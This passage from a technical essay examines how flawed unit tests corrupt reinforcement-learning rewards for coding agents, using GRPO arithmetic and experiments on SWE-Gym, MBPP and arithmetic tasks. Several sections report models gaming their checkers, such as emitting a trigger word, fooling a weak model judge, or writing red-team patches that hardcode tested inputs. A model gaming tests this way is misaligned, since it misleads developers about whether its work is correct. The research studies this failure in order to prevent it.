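Passing on the gold patch isn't enough either, because a test that checks nothing also passes. A builder therefore has to run the test on the wrong patch as well. Asking a model whether the test would reject the wrong patch is quicker but unreliable. Rajan tried this in four versions of his loop, and the model judge approved 92 tests. Running them could settle 61 of those approvals:

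| Result on the gold patch | Result on the wrong patch | Approved tests | Effect of adding the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 31 | Rejects the wrong patch |
| Pass | Pass | 16 | Leaves the wrong patch passing |
| Fail | Either | 14 | Rejects even the gold patch |

The judge was therefore wrong on 30 of the 61 tests. All 14 tests that failed on the gold patch came from the version of the loop that did not run tests on that patch first. According to the judge's verdicts, that version repaired 7 of the 8 tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. In the other three versions, 16 of the 42 approved tests still didn't reject the wrong patch.

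Running the tests also exposed two bugs in Rajan's pipeline, neither of which had produced an error message. A later experiment had overwritten the file from which some of the repair runs read their incorrect patches, so 19 of the 20 patches those runs targeted were not the ones he had verified. Another script skipped any part of a patch it couldn't apply and ran the tests anyway.

With both checks in place, Rajan had more success on training data. He obtained tests that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith trajectories, and for all 9 he had found in Open-SWE-Traces. However, each test was written to reject one wrong patch, and other wrong patches for the same task may still pass it.

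### When the gold patch is a poor standard

Running a test on the gold patch shows only that the two agree, which doesn't help if the gold patch is wrong. Suppose the gold patch for the earlier `working_days` function counts one day too many when the period starts on a Saturday. A test with the right count fails on the gold patch, so the builder discards it. A test that includes the extra day passes, but would reject any patch that counts correctly. The second check doesn't help, because a builder who compares patches with the gold patch may mistake a correct patch for a wrong one. The faulty test then passes on the gold patch and fails on the supposedly wrong patch, so it meets both checks.

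Gold patches sometimes don't fully address the issue. Rajan found 15 SWE-smith cases in which the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. A model identified these cases by reading the issue, and running more tests against the gold patch would not have revealed them.

A correct gold patch can cause the same problem when the issue allows more than one behavior. The earlier test, for example, requires −1 for dates in the wrong order, so it rejects a patch that raises an error instead. PROBE's rewrites of the gold patch can't expose this test because they all return −1. Only PROBE's model screening might catch it. SWE-ABS has a similar weakness because it treats a mutant as faulty if it behaves differently from the gold patch. A mutant that raises an error could therefore lead to a new test against raising errors, unless the model judges classify the difference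 as irrelevant to the issue. This weakness may explain some of the 53 tasks whose tests Yu, Cao and colleagues had to correct after inspecting all 500 tasks by hand.

Zhang and colleagues have the most direct safeguard against tests that require the gold patch's particular choices, because they also use other passing patches, which may have made different choices. But those patches all came from versions of one 9-billion-parameter model, so they may all reflect the same choice. They also all passed the developers' tests, so they include no correct patches that those tests reject.

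The safeguard also causes the team to discard some good tests that rightly reject a protected patch. Some protected patches are probably wrong but unconfirmed, including 172 that both model families labeled incorrect without a script to prove it.

### What repair costs

Using models to repair tests is inexpensive. Yu, Cao and colleagues put the cost of SWE-ABS at $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened, compared with $80 for UTBoost. The audit by Zhang and colleagues cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting the GPT models' agent runs. Neither figure appears to include people's time, such as the time spent manually inspecting 500 tasks for SWE-ABS.

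A cheaper audit that doesn't run any patches might be good enough for finding overly strict tests. In the SWE-Gym study, Claude's initial ratings, which were made this way, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%. But the final verdicts depend partly on those ratings, so some of the agreement is automatic.

Human review takes far more time. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and discarded 89. They report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that automatic audits had flagged in 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. Those hours probably don't include the final review, which led to edits in another 340 tasks. Even without that review, the average across all 731 tasks is 33 minutes. At that rate, reviewing the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would take about 17,700 hours, or roughly ten years of work for one person.

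One round of review isn't enough, either. In an earlier round, an automatic audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 passed. The next round still flagged 200. For 39 of these, the team found the problem only by running strong agents on the tasks and examining why the agents' patches failed.

The finished benchmark still has weak tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of its 642 tasks, once with only the information an agent normally gets and once with the tests as well. On 23 tasks it produced a wrong patch that passes, and on another 35 it was unclear whether the passing patch was wrong. One of the wrong patches is supposed to rewrite database queries but contains only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another adds a security option that blocks only the two arguments used in the tests. Having a second engineer solve each edited task could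 not have revealed these weaknesses, because an engineer trying to solve the task doesn't write patches like these.

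## How a wrong reward enters the training update

GRPO scores each patch against the other patches in its group, so one wrong reward changes the advantage of every patch in the group. Take the earlier group of eight in which two patches are correct:

| What the tests do | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every patch correctly | +1.73 and +1.73 | −0.58 each |
| Accept one wrong patch | +1.29 and +1.29 | +1.29 for the accepted one, −0.77 for the other five |
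| Reject one correct patch | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |
| Make both mistakes | +1.73 and −0.58 | +1.73 for the accepted one, −0.58 for the other five |

In the second row, the accepted wrong patch goes from −0.58 to +1.29, so the update reinforces it as much as the two correct patches. In the third row, the rejected correct patch gets the same penalty as the six wrong ones, and the update reinforces the other correct patch more than it would with perfect tests. If that patch passed because it happened to use the developers' wording for a warning, the update strongly reinforces that wording. The last row has the same two passes and six failures as the first, so the rewards don't reveal the mistakes.

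A wrong reward affects the update more when it differs from the other rewards in the group. Suppose all eight patches are wrong and the tests accept one. That patch gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Perfect tests would have produced no update, so the whole update comes from the mistake. If all eight patches are correct and the tests reject one, that patch gets −2.65. A single false positive therefore has the most influence on a task the model rarely solves, and a single false negative has the most influence on a task it nearly always solves.

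### Errors that strike at random

A training run averages over many such mistakes. The average is easiest to work out for random errors, where the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the patch is correct. Let *f* be the false positive rate and *n* the false negative rate, as before, and let $r^*$ be the reward that a patch deserves (1 or 0). A wrong patch passes with probability *f* and a correct one with probability 1 − *n*, so the expected reward is

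$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (1 - f - n)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every patch, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The remaining factor, 1 − *f* − *n*, is the pass rate of correct patches minus the pass rate of wrong ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index, or *J*. Perfect tests have a *J* of 1, and tests that pass correct and wrong patches equally often have a *J* of 0. As long as *J* is positive, the average update points in the same direction as with perfect tests but is weaker.

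GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. Suppose both error rates are 20%, so *J* is 0.6, and a quarter of the patches in a large group are correct. With perfect tests, the expected advantage of a correct patch is 2.31 higher than that of a wrong one. With these tests it is 1.26 higher, which is 54% of the difference with perfect tests rather than the 60% that *J* alone would give.

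The training update can still favour correct patches even when most rewards go to wrong ones. In the earlier example with these error rates, 69% of the rewarded patches were wrong. But correct patches made up 31% of the rewarded patches and only 10% of the attempts, so they were rewarded at a higher rate than wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this argument into a prediction about a whole training run. In their simplest version, *p* is the probability that the model's next attempt at a problem is wrong, and it changes at the rate

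$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of *J*. Wrong attempts die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. If *J* is zero, the model drifts. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate" because errors slow training without changing where the model ends up. With a *J* of 0.5, they expect training to take roughly twice as many steps.

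The prediction assumes that errors occur independently of one another, with probabilities that depend only on correctness. It also assumes small training steps, each using freshly sampled attempts. The equation describes the average course of training and leaves out the random variation from sampling only a few attempts per problem. The model must also solve the problem occasionally, because *p* never changes once it equals 1. Finally, the equation omits the penalty that many training runs apply when a model moves away from its starting point. With that penalty, *p* settles at a value that depends on *J*, so errors do lower the final accuracy.

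To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests and flipped some of the rewards at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems at the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
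|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of *J*, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The limit on answer length may also have contributed to the near-total collapse in the last row. The training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the limit, which would have added false negatives if the failing model wrote longer answers.

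At the same *J* of 0.3, false positives alone did more damage than false negatives alone, so *J* doesn't fully determine the harm. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the difference. When the model solves few problems and the tests reject most correct programs, passes are rare and each one gets a large advantage. At the model's starting accuracy, in groups of eight, a correct program's expected advantage is about 0.75 higher than a wrong one's with only false negatives, and about 0.60 higher with only false positives. (This treats all problems as equally hard, which they aren't.) The theory predicts that late in training, wrong attempts die out faster if there are no false negatives, but a model that solves a fifth of its problems is far from that stage.

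Other experiments have found less tolerance for wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although *J* was 0.4. In a second study, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The second study used a fixed number of training steps and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it left out GRPO's clipping rule, so its results don't contradict the theory. They do suggest that even if errors only slow learning ("rate, not fate"), a developer with a limited budget can still end up with a worse model.

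### Flipping one result or a whole group

Two sets of tests with the same error rates can still affect training differently, depending on which errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this with MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems, sampled 16 programs per problem, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. They then flipped test results at random in four patterns:

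- one test's result for one program,
- all three results for one program,
- one test's result for all 16 programs,
- all results for all 16 programs.

A flip turns a pass into a failure and a failure into a pass, so both error rates equal the flip rate. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems at the end of training, with a flip rate of 10%:

| What each random decision flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
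|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| One result for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less damage in both models, though most of these scores come from only one or two runs.

The arithmetic explains why whole-group flips are fairly harmless. In the earlier group of eight, flipping every reward makes the two correct patches fail and the six wrong ones pass. The correct patches then get −1.73 instead of +1.73, and the wrong ones get +0.58 instead of −0.58. Every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens with probability *p* (now the flip rate), the expected advantage is

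$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

If 20% of rewards are flipped, the training signal is on average 60% as strong as it would be with correct rewards, and it points in the right direction as long as fewer than half are flipped.

Flipping the results of individual programs has the same effect on the expected reward, but it can also give different rewards to programs that deserve the same one. If all eight patches in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group makes them all pass, so their rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing. Flipping each result separately with a probability of 10% gives at least one patch an undeserved reward in 57% of such groups. These errors affect different patches each time, so they should average out eventually, but they make each update less reliable.

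Plesner and colleagues examined whole-group flips most closely, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each flip rate. The clean runs scored 0.890, averaged over two late checkpoints. The noisy runs scored within one percentage point of that at every tested rate from 5% to 20%, but lost 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. The 95% intervals are wide. At 20%, the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it accounts only for variation between runs on the same 90 problems.

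The formula is exact only for the raw update. GRPO's clipping rule and the optimiser (the program that turns each update into new model weights) treat positive and negative advantages in ways that don't cancel exactly. The runs also kept one reliable signal, because a program without a properly marked code block always got −0.25, whatever happened to the test results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to format answers.

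In all four patterns, Plesner and colleagues redrew the random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem that got wrong rewards once usually got the right ones the next time. They also tested non-random errors by having a language model judge predict whether each program would pass its tests. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs. There was only one run for each judge, but the model trained with the smaller one seems to have learned to write incorrect programs that the judge accepts.

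### Errors that recur

A model can't learn to be lucky, so it can't learn to cause a random error. It can learn to cause a systematic error, which recurs whenever an answer has a certain property. In Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the task is arithmetic, with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, which allowed the team to add one error at a time and compare the model's rewards with its real accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps each, using a variant of GRPO, and then tested them on 500 new sums:

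| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
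| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers with displayed formulas, the models stopped using such formulas and then learned arithmetic as usual. A checker that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, but it only caused a longer delay. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify it. However, OLMo finished well below its clean score in two of the rows with false negatives, including the one with random errors, and the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap.

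Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted numbers close to the right one, the models soon learned to give close answers. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned the reward, so rewards within a group no longer differed and learning stalled.

The trigger words "Certainly" and "python" both earned the reward every time, but "Certainly" caused a stall and "python" caused a collapse. The effects differed because the reward reinforced the rest of the response along with the trigger word. The models put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly calculated correctly, whereas with "python" they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result.

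Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage answers with a given property would get from a perfect checker. Suppose three patches in the group of eight share a property. If they are the two correct patches and one wrong one, the property's conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.96. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

The team then used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate OLMo run for each. How common the phrase was before training mattered as well as its conditional advantage, as four of the runs show:

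| Trigger phrase | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy reached in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions, which the model eventually repeated instead of answering. "Let me verify" hurt accuracy about as much, but it was so rare that the model stopped using it before false rewards could make it common. Phrases associated with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare at first, and they led training to stall.

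The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how good the trained model will be. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct number, either too high or too low. This halved the accepted range, so the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. A one-sided range teaches the model to miss in that direction because the correct number is no longer in the middle of the range.

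The outcome also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But it collapsed in most runs that rewarded answers close to the right number, probably because it could already get close and exact answers earned no extra reward.

### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, there is a simple way to undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the backward correction. It replaces the observed reward with one whose expected value is the deserved reward:

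$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - n}$$

With both error rates at 20%, a passing patch gets a reward of 1.33 and a failing patch gets −0.33. A correct patch passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The average reward for a wrong patch is 0.

GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without it. Gupta and Joshi point out that the correction therefore has to come after that step. Because the correction divides by *J*, it also makes the updates noisier as *J* gets smaller. A second method, the forward correction, reweights the terms of the update and needs only the false negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimate that rate during training by having a small model recheck some of the rejected answers.

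Gupta and Joshi report that these corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points on mathematics problems with real checkers. The corrections did not help in a study that used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Both methods adjust every pass by the same amount, so they can't distinguish a deserved pass from an undeserved one. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives that a model can learn to cause.

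Occasionally using a reliable checker helps more with such errors. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker in one of every ten steps, the stalled runs mostly recovered. They had to use it in every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. No perfect checker exists for repository tasks, though an expensive review of each patch might substitute for one.

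### Where a fixed test suite fits

Apart from flaky tests, the errors of a fixed test suite are systematic. The same patch always gets the same result, and different patches that share a property tend to as well. For instance, in most of the faulty SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues found, both model families' fixes failed the same test. The same errors recur whenever such a task comes up again, so they don't average out the way errors do in the experiments with random flips.

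The formula for *J* is still useful for a single task. If a task's tests reject every correct patch but accept 10% of the wrong ones, its *J* is −0.1, and training on it makes wrong patches more likely. Averaging over the collection would hide this problem, since nine other tasks with a *J* of 0.9 each would bring the average for all ten to 0.8. GRPO compares patches only within a task, so the good tests in the other nine can't correct the rewards in the tenth.

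It is less clear that faulty tests would cause a stall or a collapse as in the arithmetic experiments, where one trigger earned the reward on every problem. The mistakes that a test suite accepts are often specific to a task. In django-10973, for example, a solution that doesn't convert the password to a string earns an undeserved reward, but leaving out that conversion doesn't help on other tasks. If the mistakes have nothing in common, the model can't turn them into a general strategy, and their effect on other tasks may look much like random error.

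Some habits, such as fixing only the reported case or ignoring other code that depends on the change, could earn undeserved rewards on many tasks, but training won't necessarily favor them. When Egashira and colleagues made "python" earn the reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, probably because correct arithmetic soon earned more reward. Training might also favor correct fixes over a habit that wrongly passes a minority of test suites, except on tasks where the agent has little chance of a correct fix. Calculating the habit's conditional advantage would require knowing whether each patch is correct, which unit tests don't reliably show.

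An agent would take longer to find a weakness in hidden tests than a model takes to find a single word, because the agent has to write a whole patch that happens to exploit the weakness. The undeserved reward also goes to all the other steps in the attempt.

False negatives may be worse in repositories than in arithmetic. A model that gets no reward for writing in English can try writing in Chinese, but an agent can't easily guess a private method name that the tests require or, as in moto-4846, the exact text of an error message. If the agent never passes, training has no success to reinforce, so the delay seen in the arithmetic experiments can last for the whole training run.

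Egashira and colleagues leave code generation to future work, and Gupta and Joshi found no study up to September 2026 that trained agents on long tasks to measure the effect of faulty checks. For short programming problems with weak tests, however, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that undeserved passes did not become more common during training in any of three model families.

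## What training on flawed tests does to a model

The most direct way to measure the harm from faulty tests is to train two copies of a model, one with better tests than the other, and compare how they perform on other tasks. Few teams have done this with real test suites. A convincing comparison takes a lot of compute because it needs several runs per set of tasks, and each run in the SWE-Gym study took 168 to 401 hours of GPU time. The experiments so far suggest that tests that reject correct patches do measurable harm, but the results conflict on tests that accept wrong patches.

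### Audited tasks against original ones

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, the model from their audit, on different sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks. The original set is the sample described earlier, in which 142 tasks have tests that reject correct patches. The audited set contains only tasks that passed the audit.

The team matched the two sets for difficulty, because easier tasks could otherwise explain a better result. Each has 77 tasks that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts and 435 that it sometimes solved. The model's average pass rate before training was 48.3% on the original set and 49.8% on the audited one. The sets share 314 tasks.

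A third set tests an easier remedy. Many developers drop the tasks that a model never solves, without looking at the tests. To imitate this, the team replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with others that the model sometimes solved.

The team did three runs per set, each with 80 training steps, 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. Every ten steps, they tested a saved copy of the model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They then tested the best copy from each run on 397 other SWE-bench Verified tasks and on 638 tasks from the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a repository with the training tasks.

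| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |

A model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than one trained on the original tasks. Training on the original tasks did not improve the score on SWE-Bench Pro.

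Each set had only three runs, and on either benchmark alone some original runs beat some audited ones. The audited runs gained an average of 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points across the two benchmarks, and the original runs gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5, so every audited run beat every original run. If the two sets were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20. This is decent evidence that the audit helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

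The result for dropping never-solved tasks is less certain, because it depends on one run that ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, which is more than the gain from the original set but less than the gain from the audited one.

The comparison may understate the harm that an unaudited collection does. The original set was already cleaner than SWE-Gym as a whole, since the team had left out broken and duplicate tasks, unclear issues, and most never-solved tasks. The comparison also used the best saved copies of the model, which left out a later decline in the original runs. On the 100 tasks used to choose those copies, the original runs' average score peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% after 80, whereas the audited runs ended at 53.0%. A developer who always used the final copy would have seen a 5-point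 gap on those tasks.

### Which faulty tasks affect the update

Under GRPO, a model learns only from groups in which the rewards differ. These are called gradient-carrying groups, where the gradient is the direction in which an update moves the model's weights. To find out how faulty tests had affected training, Zhang and colleagues examined all 3,840 groups from the three runs on the original set and found that 2,365 carried gradient.

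| Faulty tasks in the original set | Number | Share of all tasks | Share of gradient-carrying groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 16.6% | 19.5% |

The 57 never-solved faulty tasks had almost no influence. The model earned a reward on 0.8% of its attempts at them, so in nearly every group all eight attempts scored zero. Never-solved tasks that had passed the audit were also hard, but the model earned a reward on 7.6% of its attempts at those. This difference supports the audit's verdicts, which weren't based on pass rates.

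Faulty tasks waste computing power. About a fifth of all groups in the original runs received only zero rewards, and two thirds of those groups came from faulty tasks.

The 85 sometimes-solved faulty tasks supplied about a fifth of the gradient-carrying groups, or 12.2% counting only the verdicts that both model families upheld. Dropping never-solved tasks removes 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that come from faulty tasks. In runs without the never-solved tasks, sometimes-solved faulty tasks still supplied 19.9% of the gradient-carrying groups.

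A result from *Arctic-SWE*, a project by researchers at Snowflake and three universities, fits this account. The team compared two training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on R2E-Gym, one that dropped tasks the model had repeatedly failed and one that kept them. The run that dropped them averaged 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified over ten saved copies of the model, and the run that kept them averaged 53.9%. The team treats the difference as noise and drops the tasks only to save computing power.

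Some rewards in gradient-carrying groups on faulty tasks are correct. For 20 of the 85 tasks, Zhang and colleagues could disable every suspect assertion and run the tests again. Of 515 attempts that had received no reward, 153 then passed, and 26 of the 49 gradient-carrying groups contained at least one of these attempts. If the same proportion held for all 85 tasks, about a tenth of all gradient-carrying groups in the original runs would include a patch that failed only because of a suspect assertion. Some of those patches are probably wrong in ways the remaining tests miss.

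One group of eight attempts at pandas-53409, the task whose tests require a particular warning text, shows what the model learns from such rewards. All eight added a warning about the old way of passing JSON text, as the issue asks. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed. Four failed only the test of the wording, and the update penalised them exactly as much as attempts that failed for good reason. Since every attempt added a warning, the update couldn't reinforce that decision, but it could reinforce the developers' wording, which is of no use on any other task.

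The effect of training on moto-5137, whose tests also require paging for a second function, is less clearly bad. In four of five groups, all eight attempts got zero reward. In the fifth, one attempt also changed the second function and earned the reward, so the update favoured doing more than the issue asks. This might help on some tasks and cause unwanted changes on others.

### What explains the gain

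The audited tasks helped for some reason beyond giving the model more to learn from. The set without never-solved tasks had the largest share of gradient-carrying groups, 70.8%, compared with 65.9% for the audited set and 61.6% for the original. The model trained on it also earned the highest reward during training, but ended up no better than the model trained on the original set.

Two explanations remain. First, the audited set gives fewer wrong rewards. Second, the model can learn to solve the audited set's never-solved tasks, which supplied 6.9% of its gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two effects, but a run that replaced only the 85 faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved would help.

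It is also unclear whether repairing tasks is as good as replacing them. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones.

### Two other teams that filtered tasks

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a filter for the team's large collection of repository tasks. An agent explores each task's repository, then judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. Training on the filtered tasks led to better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. This agrees with the SWE-Gym study but is weaker evidence, because the team presents the results as training curves, without scores or the number of runs, and doesn't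 describe matching the tasks for difficulty. As in SWE-Gym, the tasks that a model never solved included far more bad ones than the tasks it usually solved.

*Arctic-SWE* filtered tasks from three collections by scoring model-written patches, both wrong ones and correct ones that differ from the gold patch, and by checking whether the gold patch fixes the issue. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the standard admission check, 7,500 remained, some with a rewritten issue. The team then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on these tasks and another on a control set of the same size. The copy trained on the filtered tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five comparison points.

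The filter had rejected about 91% of the tasks in the control set, though, whereas it would reject only about 58% of an ordinary sample. Because the experiment compares sound tasks with mostly faulty ones, the gap is probably larger than the improvement a developer would get from filtering an ordinary collection. The filter had also rejected tasks for several reasons, including tests that were too strict, tests that were too weak, and gold patches that didn't fix the issue, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one kind of fault.

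The project's longer runs suggest a modest benefit from filtering. Training on R2E-Gym with its original issues and tests raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. Training on the filtered pool from all three collections raised it to 65.0%, but brought no further gain on SWE-Bench Pro. The two runs also differed in some training settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a model can learn a great deal from a collection with many faulty tests. The filter judged the tests too weak in 28% of the R2E-Gym tasks and too strict in another 8%, yet training on the unfiltered collection improved the model's score by almost 15 points.

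### Rewarding wrong solutions

Developers worried about undeserved rewards before anyone ran these comparisons. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. They held that training can suffer both when tests pass incorrect code and when they fail correct code. They therefore removed problems with several valid answers, because a simple comparison of outputs could mark a correct answer as wrong, and chose tests with tricky and extreme inputs to catch incorrect code. They also dropped every problem that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 model had failed in all eight attempts, which left 8,520 problems.

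*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the effect of wrong passes in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses and analysis. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems with two different rewards. One version of the model earned its reward by passing each problem's original tests, about three on average. The other had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests instead. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

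On 292 other problems, scored with generated tests, the version trained on generated tests was 0.20 points ahead. The upper 95% confidence limit on its lead was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within that margin.

A loss of 0.75 points would not be negligible, because training improved both versions by only about 2 points. The experiment also corrected fewer errors than one would expect from the number of tests. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the generated ones, but a detailed audit found that only 47.6% of those (95% interval: 36% to 61%) were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs or mistakes in the generated tests. So roughly 7% of the rewards from the original tests went to wrong programs.

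The study also offers a way to predict, with little compute, which problems will produce undeserved rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem. A problem's "leakiness" is the share of those passing the original tests that fail the generated ones. Leakiness closely matched the share of each problem's rewards that were undeserved during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical order). On the 77 problems with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the generated tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. However, the method needs a second, stronger set of tests, which most repository tasks don't have.

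For repository tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the audited set again, this time with the tests they had built from its wrong patches. The new tests made no detectable difference. The model scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, and the gain came from one good run out of three.

The model also barely learned to pass the new tests. Training with them raised the share of attempts that passed them by only 0.4 points in one run and 1.8 in another. On the 143 tasks that had the new tests, the model earned about 13 points less reward than the model trained without them, but patches from the earlier runs lost about as much reward when the team applied the new tests to them.

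*Arctic-SWE* found a much larger effect. Its filter identified 5,351 tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch even though the gold patch is sound. One task, from the image library Pillow, is to fix a function for inverting images that fails on black-and-white images. The only test used for the reward calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns the full reward. A language model wrote stronger tests for most of these tasks, and the team trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

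With the stronger tests, the model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. With the original tests, it reached no more than 55.5% in the first 350 steps. Both sets contain the same tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. But chance could, since each version seems to have had only one run. In the SWE-Gym study, three runs on the same original tasks ended as much as 4.2 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

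Part of the effect may also come from a training rule that permanently drops a task once all eight attempts in a group have passed. With weak tests, the rule can drop a task that the model hasn't solved properly. By step 250, the run with the original tests had dropped 40.9% of its tasks, and the run with stronger tests had dropped 29.0%.

### Why the results disagree

| | MBPP | SWE-Gym | Three larger collections |
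|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tasks | 250 | 512 | 4,889 |
| Tasks with new tests | All | 143 | Nearly all |
| Training steps | 400 | 80 | At least 350 |
| Runs per version | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain from the stronger tests | 0.2 points | −0.1 and +1.1 points | At least 3.6 points after 200 steps |

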